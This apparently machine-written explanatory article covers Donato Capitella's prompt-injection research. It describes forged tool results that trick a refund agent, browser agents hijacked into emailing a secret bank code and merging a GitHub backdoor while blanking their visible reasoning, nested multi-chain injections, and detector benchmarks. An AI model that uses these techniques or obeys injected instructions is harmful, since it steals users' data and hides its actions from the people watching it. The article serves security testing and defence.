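# Donato Capitella on prompt injection and the security of LLM applications

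## Capitella's career and his explanation of prompt injection

Donato Capitella is a software engineer and penetration tester, someone companies pay to find security holes in their systems before criminals do. Since 2023 he has worked on the security of applications that use large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. His main subject is prompt injection, an attack in which text supplied as data makes an LLM application follow the attacker's instructions. Capitella thinks nobody yet knows how to prevent this within the model itself, and he advises developers to design their applications on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

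### From curiosity to client work

In *Threat modeling LLM apps*, a 2024 interview on the Practical AI podcast, Capitella said that he had "stumbled" into the field. Machine learning had bored him at university about twelve years earlier, and he wanted to know how it had produced ChatGPT. His interest at first had nothing to do with security. He studied, built his own neural networks and started a YouTube channel about what he was learning. Then clients of his employer, the security consultancy WithSecure, began asking about generative AI, and in 2023 he started testing what they were building. He is now a principal security consultant at Reversec. According to his speaker biography for the 2026 Vienna conference of OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, he has over 15 years of experience in offensive security and software engineering and is the lead developer of Spikee, an open-source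 tool for testing LLM applications.

The YouTube project became LLM Chronicles. Capitella (2024) described it in the slides for his conference talk, *Should you let ChatGPT control your browser?*, as a series of whiteboard animations and coding labs that teach deep learning and LLMs, "+ the security bits". Lessons of one to four minutes start with a single artificial neuron and build up to networks with several layers, then cover the matrix multiplications inside them and the graphics chips that carry these out. The next lessons cover training: preparing and splitting a dataset, measuring error with a loss function, reducing it by gradient descent, and refining gradient descent as practitioners do. The security videos are mostly longer and cover agents, Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Spikee. Most of the recent uploads concern running open models on AMD hardware, including *AMD MI50 32GB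 for Local AI*, which was at the top of the channel's video list at one point in 2026.

His main public appearances are the November 2024 DeepSec talk that those slides come from; a second podcast interview, Practical AI's *Agentic security* (2025); and a BSidesLuxembourg talk on filters for LLM applications, *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once* (Capitella, 2026).

### One email summariser, three attacks

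In an application that summarises email, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails all go into the LLM's context, which is all the text the model receives at one time. If the application can also take actions, it is an agent, meaning a program in which an LLM chooses actions and software carries them out. The functions an agent can call, such as reading a mailbox or sending a reply, are its tools.

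In a jailbreak, the user types a prompt that gets the summariser to write something its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. In direct prompt injection, the user is also the attacker but enters the hostile text as data, for example by pasting in an "email" full of commands that make the application do some other job instead of summarising. In indirect prompt injection, a third party writes and sends the email, and the victim is the user who asks for a summary in good faith. In his slides, Capitella sorts the cases by who attacks and where the text enters. The categories overlap in practice, since injected text often uses the phrasing of jailbreaks, and in conversation he tends to use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably.

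Capitella demonstrated indirect prompt injection on a real product in May 2024. *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* describes an attack in which the mailbox of a Gemini Advanced user contained an attacker's email. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, Google's assistant produced one and added a notice offering an upgrade. The notice asked the user to submit an "activation code", which was a confidential code that Gemini had found in another email and disguised. The attack relied on deceiving the user because Google had blocked less noticeable ways to extract the data. When Capitella tried to make Gemini display an image whose web address contained the stolen data, which a browser would have fetched without a click, the session ended with an error. Links that carried data in the same way also failed. Google acknowledged his report but told him that it would not fix the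 problem for the moment. Google now warns on its help page that Gemini in Gmail may leave a malicious message out of a summary or give no summary.

### The question he will not answer

When the interviewer on Practical AI asked which LLM was the most secure, Capitella replied that he did not know what a secure LLM was. He compared the question to asking whether a knife is safe. A knife that cuts well can also hurt someone, so the sensible question is whether the cook is using it properly.

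So he asks what data the developer feeds to the model, what the attacker can control, and who the victim is. The first answer shows what is worth stealing, and together the three form what security people call a threat model. For the summariser, the data is a mailbox that includes login codes, anybody who knows the address controls some of the text, and the victim is the mailbox's owner. If the same model runs behind a translation page with a single user and no tools, a successful injection produces an odd translation. In his first article on the subject, *Synthetic Recollections*, which WithSecure Labs published in 2023, Capitella had argued that the same injection can be negligible in isolation and serious once the model has tools.

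He goes slightly too far in saying that an attacker can extract only what the developer fed in. His interviewer mentioned people who got ChatGPT to output personal data by telling it to repeat one word over and over, and that data came from the model's training. But the model maker is mostly responsible for that leak, and Capitella's three questions are the right place to start for a company deciding whether to connect a chatbot to its customer records. The abstract of his 2026 talk again focuses on testing the application rather than the model in isolation.

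Still, "which LLM?" is a better question than he allows. In 2026 tests discussed below, the same kind of attack worked almost nine times as often on one model as on another from the same company. That difference should matter to a buyer, even though it doesn't show whether the application around the model is secure.

### Why a database can do what a model cannot

Capitella gives two reasons why prompt injection persists. For the first, he compares it with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by joining its own fixed text to whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types SQL, the database runs that as well.

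Developers can prevent this problem with parameterised queries. SQL is a formal language, and a database parses each command into a syntax tree, which distinguishes instructions from values. With a parameterised query, the developer sends the command with blanks in it. The database fixes the command's structure before it puts the visitor's text into the blanks as values, so the text cannot become a command, whatever it contains.

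Capitella argues that in prompt injection, the LLM takes the place of the database and the whole context that of the command. Nothing corresponds to the syntax tree. The developer's instruction to summarise and the attacker's sentence in the email are both natural language in one sequence of tokens, and the model has to infer from wording, position and formatting which to act on.

Developers can help the model by putting markers around untrusted text and training it to treat the marked text as data rather than instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini on an "instruction hierarchy", meant to give some instructions priority over others. WithSecure's *Generative AI security* reports that the firm's researchers fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3 8B, with special markers for the same purpose. Capitella calls the hierarchy "a good effort". He also recalls that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny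 the Prompter broke GPT-4o mini three, or perhaps ten, minutes after its release.

The comparison with SQL injection holds up well because it concerns guarantees. A parameterised query guarantees that the database treats input as data, whereas training only makes a model more likely to do so, and no amount of training provides the same guarantee. But the comparison doesn't show how often models fail. It would be equally true of a model that confused data with instructions once in ten attempts and one that did so once in ten million.

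### Counting the sequences

His second reason is about size. Capitella asked his Practical AI audience to picture a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 positions. Each position can hold any token, so the number of possible sequences is

50,000^100,000 = 10^(100,000 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^469,897.

A Rubik's cube has 43 quintillion arrangements (roughly 4 × 10^19), which he called "a drop in the sea" compared with the number of possible prompts. Developers align their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. On Capitella's slides, this training covers the common, expected prompts, where the model behaves. The rest of the space is open to attackers, and nobody knows what the model will do there. He said that realistically aligning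 an LLM would require a method that covers almost the whole space, which looked intractable to him. He added that he would love somebody to come on the next episode and prove him wrong.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Even a ten-token context allows about 10^47 sequences, far more than any training set could hold, yet models handle new ten-word sentences well because training on some examples changes their behaviour on similar ones. If training had to cover every possible sequence, an LLM could not translate a new sentence or summarise a new email. Most of the 10^469,897 sequences are also gibberish, which is of no use to an attacker.

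A weaker version of the argument still holds. Generalisation makes a model behave well on typical inputs, but an attacker can keep looking for unusual inputs on which it fails. The space of possible inputs is too large to search exhaustively, so developers cannot show by testing that none of these exceptions remain. How much work it takes to find one is an empirical question, and laboratories have begun to publish figures on it.

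### What the 2026 figures show

The numbers come mostly from system cards, the test reports that laboratories publish with new models. Anthropic's are the most detailed, and its Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is a useful baseline. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack on the model worked 4.7 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. Rivals including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates of up to 92 per cent.

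Testers who kept hunting for exceptions succeeded more often, though less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. At a success rate of 4.7 per cent, at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt. The success rate also depends on where the model works. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time, or 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's extra safeguards on.

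Later models did much better. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* took its figures from the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 50.7 per cent of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 5.9 per cent against Mythos Preview, a stronger model that was not then on sale. Safeguards cut the Opus 4.8 figure to 0.5 per cent. In July, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of 2.0 per cent against Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 on a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts.

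This fits poorly with Capitella's 2024 remark, which he called counterintuitive, that bigger and more capable models can typically be jailbroken in more ways. The remark is plausible because some attacks work only on models that can understand them. His slides cite a jailbreak that uses pictures made of keyboard characters, and he warns of attacks in languages that safety training hardly covered. Yet in the browser figures the most capable model was the hardest to hijack, and Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. Laboratories were working on robustness over the same period, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of capability. They do show that newer models have not, on the whole, become easier to attack, even if there are more ways to attack them.

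The trend is not perfectly smooth. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found the model and its safeguards less effective at blocking prompt injection, and objected that Anthropic had put the regression under a reassuring headline. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, so the model could have set a record on one benchmark and regressed on other tests.

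A score of zero weakens Capitella's argument less than it might seem to. By a standard rule of thumb, no successes in 129 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will invent. An attacker who can email a million people would be content with a far lower rate. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Such a test provides little evidence about the attacks that worry Capitella, which nobody has tried yet. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

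Capitella was right that safety can't be proven, and "intractable" is a fair word for guaranteeing it. But he was too pessimistic about how far training and filters could reduce the rate of successful attacks.

### A prediction about dangerous instructions

In the same 2024 interview, Capitella predicted that in one or two years people would not be much concerned about someone getting an LLM to explain how to cook methamphetamine or build a bomb at home. He said it would still matter if an attacker used an LLM application against a victim, to steal data or trigger a consequential action. He knew this view was unpopular.

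The two years have passed, and the laboratories still care a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 assesses the model's capabilities in chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic made this assessment, along with others of automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the gravest risks from its models. The company also put classifiers in front of Claude Fable 5 to flag requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, among other subjects. Fable 5 then either refuses the request or, according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, passes it to a weaker model. Anthropic is worried enough about these risks to accept that the classifiers will sometimes get in the way of legitimate work.

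However, Capitella's examples were drugs and home-made bombs, and on those he has more of a case. When a researcher claimed in 2026 to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already available in public sources, with no meaningful help towards real-world harm. A company that answers this way no longer treats every forbidden output as an emergency. It is still concerned about cases where a model could give real help with a weapon, and Capitella's forecast made no exception for those.

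## How the attacks on agents and chained models work

Most of Capitella's demonstrations show the kind of attack he expected to remain important. Three studies from his time at WithSecure cover a shop assistant that can pay refunds, a browser agent with access to its user's accounts, and a fitness application that passes each request through several LLM calls.

### The ReAct loop

In the ReAct ("reason and act") design, a program called the executor carries out the actions the model chooses. In the instructions, the developer lists the available tools and tells the model to write its reasoning as a "Thought" and to name a tool and its input in a fixed format. The executor looks for text in this format, runs the tool and adds the result to the context under the label "Observation". The model then receives the whole context again and writes its next Thought. The loop ends when the model gives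 a final answer instead of naming another tool.

The model's only record of what it has done, including which tools it has used, is the transcript in its context. In 2023 that transcript was often plain text, so a user could type lines that looked just like the executor's.

### Forging a tool result

*Synthetic Recollections* describes an attack that exploits this. WithSecure Labs published the paper without a byline, but Pilkey (2023), in *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents*, credits Capitella with the research and the chatbot he attacked, an assistant for a fictional bookshop. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and LangChain, a popular library for building LLM applications. It had four tools, which looked up the customer's orders, checked the current date, retrieved the refund policy and paid refunds. The policy allowed refunds only for orders that were placed more than two weeks earlier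 and had not yet shipped. The developer's instructions tied the conversation to one customer's ID and told the model to look up the date instead of taking the customer's word for it.

The assistant handled honest requests well. The customer had placed two orders on 27 September 2023, one for *The Great Gatsby* ($6.99, not yet shipped) and one for *To Kill a Mockingbird* ($7.99, already delivered). When he asked for a refund on *Gatsby* on 4 October, the assistant used all three lookup tools and refused because only a week had passed. He did not get the refund by telling it that the date was later.

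Capitella then added a few lines to the refund request, formatted as a call to the date tool and its result, which gave the date as 30 November. The assistant didn't look up the date, because its context already seemed to contain the answer.

Next he forged the list of orders to show that the shop had not shipped *To Kill a Mockingbird*, that the order was dated 27 August, and that the book had cost $7,000.99. The assistant skipped the real order list, applied the policy to the forged one and refunded that amount. Capitella did not need to forge the date this time, since an order from August was already more than two weeks old.

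Neither attack needed a jailbreak, because GPT-4 was applying the refund rules correctly, but to false facts. Training a model to obey its developer more strictly would do little good here, since the developer had told it to decide based on tool results. The model would have to distinguish a real tool result from an imitation. That is easier in newer agents, where the model requests a tool through a dedicated interface and the result comes back separately from the user's message. This should make Capitella's forgery harder, although the model still has to treat the two differently.

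### Getting the model to issue the action

Capitella's other method was to make the model write the action itself. He asked the assistant to repeat text containing a correctly formatted action for a $10,000.99 refund. When the model repeated it, the executor found the action in the output and ran it. The executor cannot distinguish an action the model is quoting from one it has chosen.

This method can trigger any action the tools allow, but only if the model complies. GPT-4 refused to repeat a line requesting another customer's orders until Capitella disguised the customer number as an order number. Using such a disguise is much closer to a jailbreak than forging the order list was.

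In both cases the assistant becomes a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The customer couldn't pay himself a refund, but the assistant could and did so on his behalf.

The attacker in these examples is the customer, typing into the chat window. WithSecure Labs also described an indirect version, in which someone hides instructions in a book review that the assistant later retrieves, but did not demonstrate it. The attacks relied on the names of the tools and the format of their results, which Capitella knew because he had built the assistant. An outsider would have to discover them. His refund tool paid whatever amount the model gave it, without checking it against the shop's records.

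### A chatbot to practise on

WithSecure used the same idea in a challenge for the BSides London 2023 capture-the-flag competition, where players break into deliberately weak systems to find hidden "flags". The challenge became the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, a public practice project. Starlog's *Inside the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* describes it as a simulated banking chatbot with two tools, one that returns the current user's ID and one that returns the transactions for a given ID.

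The instructions in Roland-s-Demo-Org's *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent*, a copy of the project, list two flags. For the first, the player has to obtain another customer's transactions, using either an ordinary injection claiming that the user's ID has changed or a forged result from the ID tool. The instructions recommend the forged result as reliable.

The second flag is a user's password. To get it, the player forges an ID that is really a fragment of SQL, which the transactions tool passes to the database as part of a query. The player also has to forge a Thought telling the model to use the ID unchanged, because otherwise the model is unlikely to accept something that looks so little like an ID. Parameterised queries would stop this attack but not the first, in which the forged ID is valid but belongs to somebody else.

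The project originally required GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not use tools reliably. This fits Capitella's remark about more capable models, since an attacker who wants to hijack an agent has no use for a model that cannot work as one.

### Hijacking a browser

A browser agent reads web pages written by strangers, so people other than the user can attack it. WithSecure tested this on Taxy AI, an open-source research preview of a browser extension that lets an LLM click and type on the user's behalf. The study names no author, but Capitella gave a DeepSec talk with the same title and showed part of the study's hostile email in his slides.

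Taxy adapts the ReAct loop. At each step it sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's task, the model's earlier Thoughts and actions, and a simplified copy of the current page with a number for each button and text field. The model replies with a Thought and one action, such as clicking a numbered button. Taxy carries out the action without asking for approval, reads the page again and repeats the process.

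In the first attack, the attacker emails a user, who then asks the agent to read their new messages. In the email, the attacker claims that the user has set a new, urgent task. When the agent opens the email, its text enters the model's context with the rest of the page. The agent then searches the mailbox for a secret bank code, finds it in another message and emails it to the attacker.

This takes several steps on different pages. Taxy removes each page from the context when the agent leaves it, but keeps the model's Thoughts. In the hostile email, the attacker told the model to repeat the new task in full in every Thought, so the instructions stayed in the context after the agent left the email. The attacker also explained which parts of the mail form to click, which required knowing which mail program the victim used.

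The second attack took place on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The attacker submitted a backdoor in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Its description included instructions in Unicode characters that the browser does not display. The attacker also filed a bug report with a visible instruction to open the pull request, placed inside what looked like a technical error log. The project's owner asked the agent to review the open bug reports and make recommendations. The agent opened the attacker's report, followed the link to the pull request and merged the malicious code into the project.

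In both attacks, the LLM took long enough over each step that a user watching the screen could see the agent doing something unrelated to the task and stop it. Taxy also displayed and logged the agent's Thoughts. The GitHub attacker tried to keep the attack out of them by telling the model to write only a single uninformative word as its Thought. WithSecure found that an agent whose only memory is its Thoughts loses track of a longer task if they are blank, and is likely to get stuck in a loop. The GitHub attack probably avoided this because the second page supplied fresh instructions. WithSecure warned that if an agent had a separate memory hidden from the user, an attacker could keep the task there and fill the visible Thoughts with something harmless.

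The protection also assumes that somebody is watching, and the appeal of a browser agent is largely that nobody has to.

Taxy was a prototype, but researchers have since found similar weaknesses in commercial products. Trail of Bits, a security company, found four injection techniques that could take private Gmail data through the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. In 2026, University of Washington researchers found conditions under which one website could steal information from another in Comet, Chrome with Gemini, and Claude for Chrome. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. David Kohlbrenner, a senior member of the team, said that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

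### Attacking a series of models

Many applications use more than one LLM call to answer a request. Each call, with its own instructions, is an LLM chain, and its output becomes the input of the next. Capitella's *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* uses an example application, the Workout Planner, which he built on GPT-4o to resemble systems he had tested for clients.

Suppose a user asks for a muscle-building plan with three sessions a week and none on Mondays. The enrichment chain rewrites this as a fuller request that mentions exercises, sets and repetitions. The routing chain selects the part of the application that should handle the rewritten request. The plan chain then produces the workout in JSON, a format for structured data. Its output should contain only numbers that identify exercises in a database or specify sets and repetitions. The summary chain turns these numbers into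 a readable description.

Capitella first tried an ordinary jailbreak, which asked for ransomware code and told the model not to use JSON. The enrichment chain complied, but the application needed a JSON object containing a rewritten request and stopped with an error when it found none. A tester would see only the error and record a failed attack, even though the jailbreak had worked on the first model.

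His other attack is a less convincing example of a hidden success. The prompt told the model to ignore everything else and print a hateful sentence. The enrichment chain dropped that instruction and wrote a harmless request for home exercise ideas, which the routing chain rejected as unsupported. The attack failed at the first step, so a tester would have been correct to report it as a failure.

An attack on the whole series has to give each chain the output that the next one expects. Capitella did this by nesting one injection inside another, which he compared to Russian dolls:

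1. The outer layer tells the enrichment chain to put a specified text, containing the remaining layers, in the normal field for the rewritten request.
2. That text tells the routing chain that the workout planner is the only available destination.
3. It then tells the plan chain to produce a normal workout but add one more field to the JSON, with a sentence of the attacker's choosing inside.
4. The summary chain receives the JSON, reads the sentence in the extra field as an instruction and writes whatever it asks for.

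The third layer defeats the application's main protection. A plan made only of numbers cannot contain an instruction, but the application did not enforce that restriction. Reversec Labs' *Multi-Chain LLM Workout Planner*, the project's code repository, has functions that validate the JSON, but the extra field evidently got past them.

So far the attacker has only changed a summary on their own screen. To show how this could lead to data theft, Capitella assumed that the application would accept a request from a link. The attacker puts the nested injection in the link and persuades someone else to click it. The application adds the victim's profile to its prompts to tailor the workout. The injection makes the summary chain include an image whose web address contains that profile, so loading the image sends the profile to the attacker's server. Google had blocked this method in Gemini. In the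 demonstration, the attack revealed a fictional user's name, age, height, weight and lack of exercise experience.

The link works much like reflected cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a website sends hostile code from a link back to the visitor's browser. The attack works only if the victim clicks the link, the application takes requests from links, and the page loads images from any server. The attacker must also know enough about four sets of hidden instructions to write a layer for each, and Capitella had written all four sets himself.

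### How often such attacks work

The three studies show that the attacks are possible, but they don't report success rates or how many versions of each payload failed before one worked. Capitella also built two of the targets, the bookshop and the Workout Planner. The best evidence that such attacks work beyond demonstrations is the flaw he found in a real programming tool, which WithSecure's *Prompt Injection in JetBrains Rider AI Assistant* describes. Hostile text in a piece of code could make the assistant leak data when a programmer asked it to explain that code. Capitella reported the problem in June 2024, and JetBrains confirmed a fix about five weeks later.

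Success rates come from another source, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026). Rashidi gave agents 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report, that each involved three tools. Rashidi added a hostile instruction to a genuine tool result, which is closer to the mailbox theft than to the forged order list, and varied its depth, meaning its position in the sequence of tool calls. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used the attacker's email address, or a similar target, in a tool call. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, with 20 trials at each depth.

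| Depth of the hostile instruction | Trials in which the agent reached it | Trials in which the agent followed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The rate falls mainly because the agent often finished its task before it reached the hostile text. Every task ends before depth 4, so an agent could reach depths 4 and 5 only by making unnecessary calls. Rashidi suggests that a model is also harder to divert once it has seen several harmless results. That may be true, but seven trials each at depths 2 and 3 are too few to tell.

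WithSecure's mailbox attack avoided this obstacle because the user had asked the agent to open the new emails, which included the attacker's. In other respects the attack was harder, since the agent had to stay on the new task across several pages, whereas Rashidi needed it to make only one wrong tool call. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the mailbox attack would work. It is still high for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank some instructions above others.

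Rashidi ran the same tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and recorded no successful attacks at any depth. With 20 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 16.1 per cent. Even this limit overstates Haiku's resistance, because in 9 of the 20 trials at depth 1 it called no tools and never saw the hostile text. The same formula gives an upper limit of about 26 per cent for the 11 trials that did test its resistance.

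Rashidi goes further and predicts that the attack's success rate against Haiku would rise towards 60 per cent if Haiku had to use tools in every task, but the data point the other way. GPT-4o mini followed the instruction in 12 of the 18 trials in which the instruction reached it, and Haiku in none of 11. Haiku was probably the more resistant model, though this result doesn't show that it is immune. The tool results were also simulated, and Rashidi ran each task only once per condition, so the trials are weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

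The wording of the attack also seems to matter. At depth 1, a plain note asking GPT-4o mini to send the data elsewhere worked in 5 of 20 trials, while text that gave the model a new role worked in 15. Rashidi describes this range as statistically insignificant, but compared each wording only with the original, which claimed authority and worked in 12 trials. Fisher's exact test, which Rashidi used for the other comparisons, gives a p-value of about 0.004 for 5 against 15. The urgent announcements in WithSecure's payloads may therefore have helped those attacks succeed, but a filter that looks only for such announcements would miss the plain note.

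Newer agents have done better in larger tests. Willison (2026), a software developer, reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in a test the company commissioned in July of its coding agent, Claude Code. The models were running in "auto mode", the setting Anthropic relies on to protect users from such attacks. But Willison later reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that worked 80 per cent of the time.

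## Spikee and the limits of prompt-injection detectors

A tester can watch hundreds of attacks fail and still miss one that works, as Rehberger's attack on auto mode showed. Penetration testers also have a deadline for testing a client's application, so they have to decide which attacks are worth the time.

Capitella built Spikee (Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation), which WithSecure released in January 2025. In *Spikee*, his article introducing the tool, he argued that running thousands of generic prompt injections against a single feature would be "costly, slow, and inefficient". Many existing benchmarks also tested whether a model would produce harmful or unethical content, but a company that has built an email summariser has more use for a list of emails that make the summariser leak data. According to the abstract for *Another Prompt Bites the Dust*, a 2025 talk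 at 44CON, the method came from two years of testing corporate applications in "time-constrained assessments".

On the package page for an early version of *Spikee*, Reversec said the tool was meant to show testers how easily an attacker could compromise a system and whether familiar techniques would be enough. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has since applied a similar idea to models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

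### How a test runs

A basic Spikee test has four steps:

1. The tester collects three kinds of text: ordinary documents, such as emails; jailbreak wordings; and instructions that state the attacker's goal.
2. Spikee combines them into a dataset, in which each entry is a document with a jailbreak and an instruction inside it. The tester can choose where in the document the hostile text goes and what surrounds it.
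3. A short script sends each entry to the target, which can be a model, a filter or a whole application.
4. Spikee searches each response for a canary, a string that should appear only if the attack has worked. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts is the attack success rate.

Searching for a canary is quick, and two testers will get the same answer. But it only works if a successful attack leaves a recognisable string in a response that the tester can see. A canary search would have missed the jailbreak that worked on the Workout Planner's first model.

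Spikee's first release worked through a fixed list. Version 0.9.4, documented in Reversec's *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*, can also generate new variations when an attack fails and continue an attack over several turns of conversation. Reversec has added a web interface and a dataset from January 2026, and has dropped LangChain to reduce Spikee's dependencies.

The current version of Spikee can also use a second LLM to judge whether an attack succeeded when a canary can't show it, for example when the tester wants to know whether a reply is harmful. Capitella had warned on Practical AI that an attacker can also use prompt injection on the judge. Testers can't reach a judging model from some clients' networks, so in February 2026 Thomas Cross and Capitella published a Reversec guide to saving the responses and judging them later.

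### Nineteen successes in sixty attempts

Capitella's worked example is LLM WebMail, a demonstration application that summarises a user's inbox. He gave it three emails: a meeting reminder, a password-reset message, and a colleague's note about holiday cover, which contained the attack. The attack was meant to leak the reset code through an image's web address, the trick that Google had blocked in Gemini. Spikee produced 60 versions of the holiday email, and 19 worked, an attack success rate of 31.67 per cent.

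The hostile text succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts (40 per cent) when Capitella put it on its own lines in the email, and in 7 of 30 (23.33 per cent) when he put it in parentheses. If both placements were equally effective, a gap at least this large would appear about 27 per cent of the time by Fisher's exact test, so the result is weak evidence that one works better than the other.

The rates for individual jailbreak types are even less reliable. Spikee listed 15 types, and the one called "training" scored 100 per cent from only two attempts. Both used the same wording, once in each of the two placements. Even if the attempts had been independent, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true rate from 16 to 100 per cent, and two failures out of two with a rate from zero to 84 per cent. The "do anything now" jailbreak, which tells the model that it is an agent with no limits, failed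 all six times. Capitella had named it on Practical AI as one of his favourites.

The overall rate also depends on which types are on the list. Seven of them never worked, and they account for 24 of the 60 attempts. Without them, the rate for the same application would have been 19 in 36, or 53 per cent. In either case, an attacker needs only one of the 19 emails that worked.

The rate is more useful for comparing an application before and after a change, one of the uses Capitella suggests. The tool's website, Reversec's *Spikee* (2025), gives an example from tests with a December 2024 dataset of 1,912 entries. Attacks succeeded 36 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini with a bare prompt. The rate fell to zero when the testers put markers around the untrusted document and added a system message, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. The same two additions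 barely changed the rate for Llama 3.3 70B, which was 90 per cent before and 91 per cent after. This supports Capitella's preference for testing the application, since a ranking of bare models could not have shown either result.

Capitella warns that a low attack success rate, even zero, does not show that an application is secure. The first version of Spikee tried known patterns and did not adapt its attacks to how the defence responded. He pointed to published adaptive attacks that had succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time against leading models. The newer version adapts to some extent, though Reversec cautioned in 2025 that its methods might not match the strongest in the research literature.

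### What the detectors caught

Spikee can also test guardrails, which are filters outside the main model that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as unsafe. A prompt-injection detector is a guardrail that checks for hostile instructions. It is often a small classifier that labels each piece of text as safe or unsafe, and it can miss attacks or flag harmless text.

Reversec tested several detectors with version 0.1 of Spikee, using 238 malicious prompts and 30 benign documents.

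| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms on benign documents |
|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 100% | 3.33% |
| Azure Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | 91.18% | 13.33% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon), high setting | 87.82% | 3.33% |
| Meta PromptGuard, injection label | 75.63% | 33.33% |
| Meta PromptGuard, jailbreak label | 44.12% | 10% |

Reversec gave Azure a precision of 98.19 per cent, meaning that almost all of its alarms were correct. That figure is right for the test, in which eight out of nine texts were attacks. In a real mailbox nearly everything is harmless. If a share π of documents is malicious, and a detector catches a share r of the attacks and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

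precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If one document in 1,000 is malicious, 100,000 documents include 100 attacks. At the Azure rates, the detector catches 91 of them but also flags 13.33 per cent of the 99,900 harmless documents, which is 13,320 false alarms. Only 0.68 per cent of its alerts are correct. At the AWS rates, 2.6 per cent of alerts are correct.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only 30 benign documents, of which Azure wrongly flagged four and AWS one. The 95 per cent interval for Azure is about 4 to 31 per cent, and even at 4 per cent, fewer than 3 per cent of alerts would be correct. For AWS the interval is about 0.1 to 17 per cent, so the share of correct alerts could be anywhere from half of one per cent to about half. A buyer would want to test on thousands of benign documents, preferably the company's own.

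The results are also old. In 2025 Microsoft announced Spotlighting, an addition to Prompt Shields intended to improve its detection of indirect attacks. Newer comparisons exist, but they use different attacks, and the rates vary widely with the test set. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* reports that Azure detected 27.9 per cent of attacks with 2.4 per cent false alarms, and AWS detected 5.7 per cent with 0.3 per cent. It ranks a product from GuardionAI, a rival vendor, first, so it is poor evidence of which detector is best. Even with these lower false-alarm rates, less than 2 per cent of either product's alerts would be correct if one document in 1,000 were malicious.

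*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) tested guardrail products on 80,000 prompts in Dutch. The best product, Cisco AI Defense, had an F1 score of 0.845. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks detected, so a product with this score that did equally well on both would have missed 15.5 per cent of the attacks.

A detector may also do well on a public test because its developers trained it on similar examples. F5's *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, one of the strongest detectors on public benchmarks, fell from about 91 per cent accuracy to 33.8 per cent on attack prompts that were new to it. Only one of the models F5 tested, made by IBM, held up reasonably well. InjecGuard's perfect score on Spikee's 238 prompts therefore does not guarantee that it will detect new attacks.

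### Trying again

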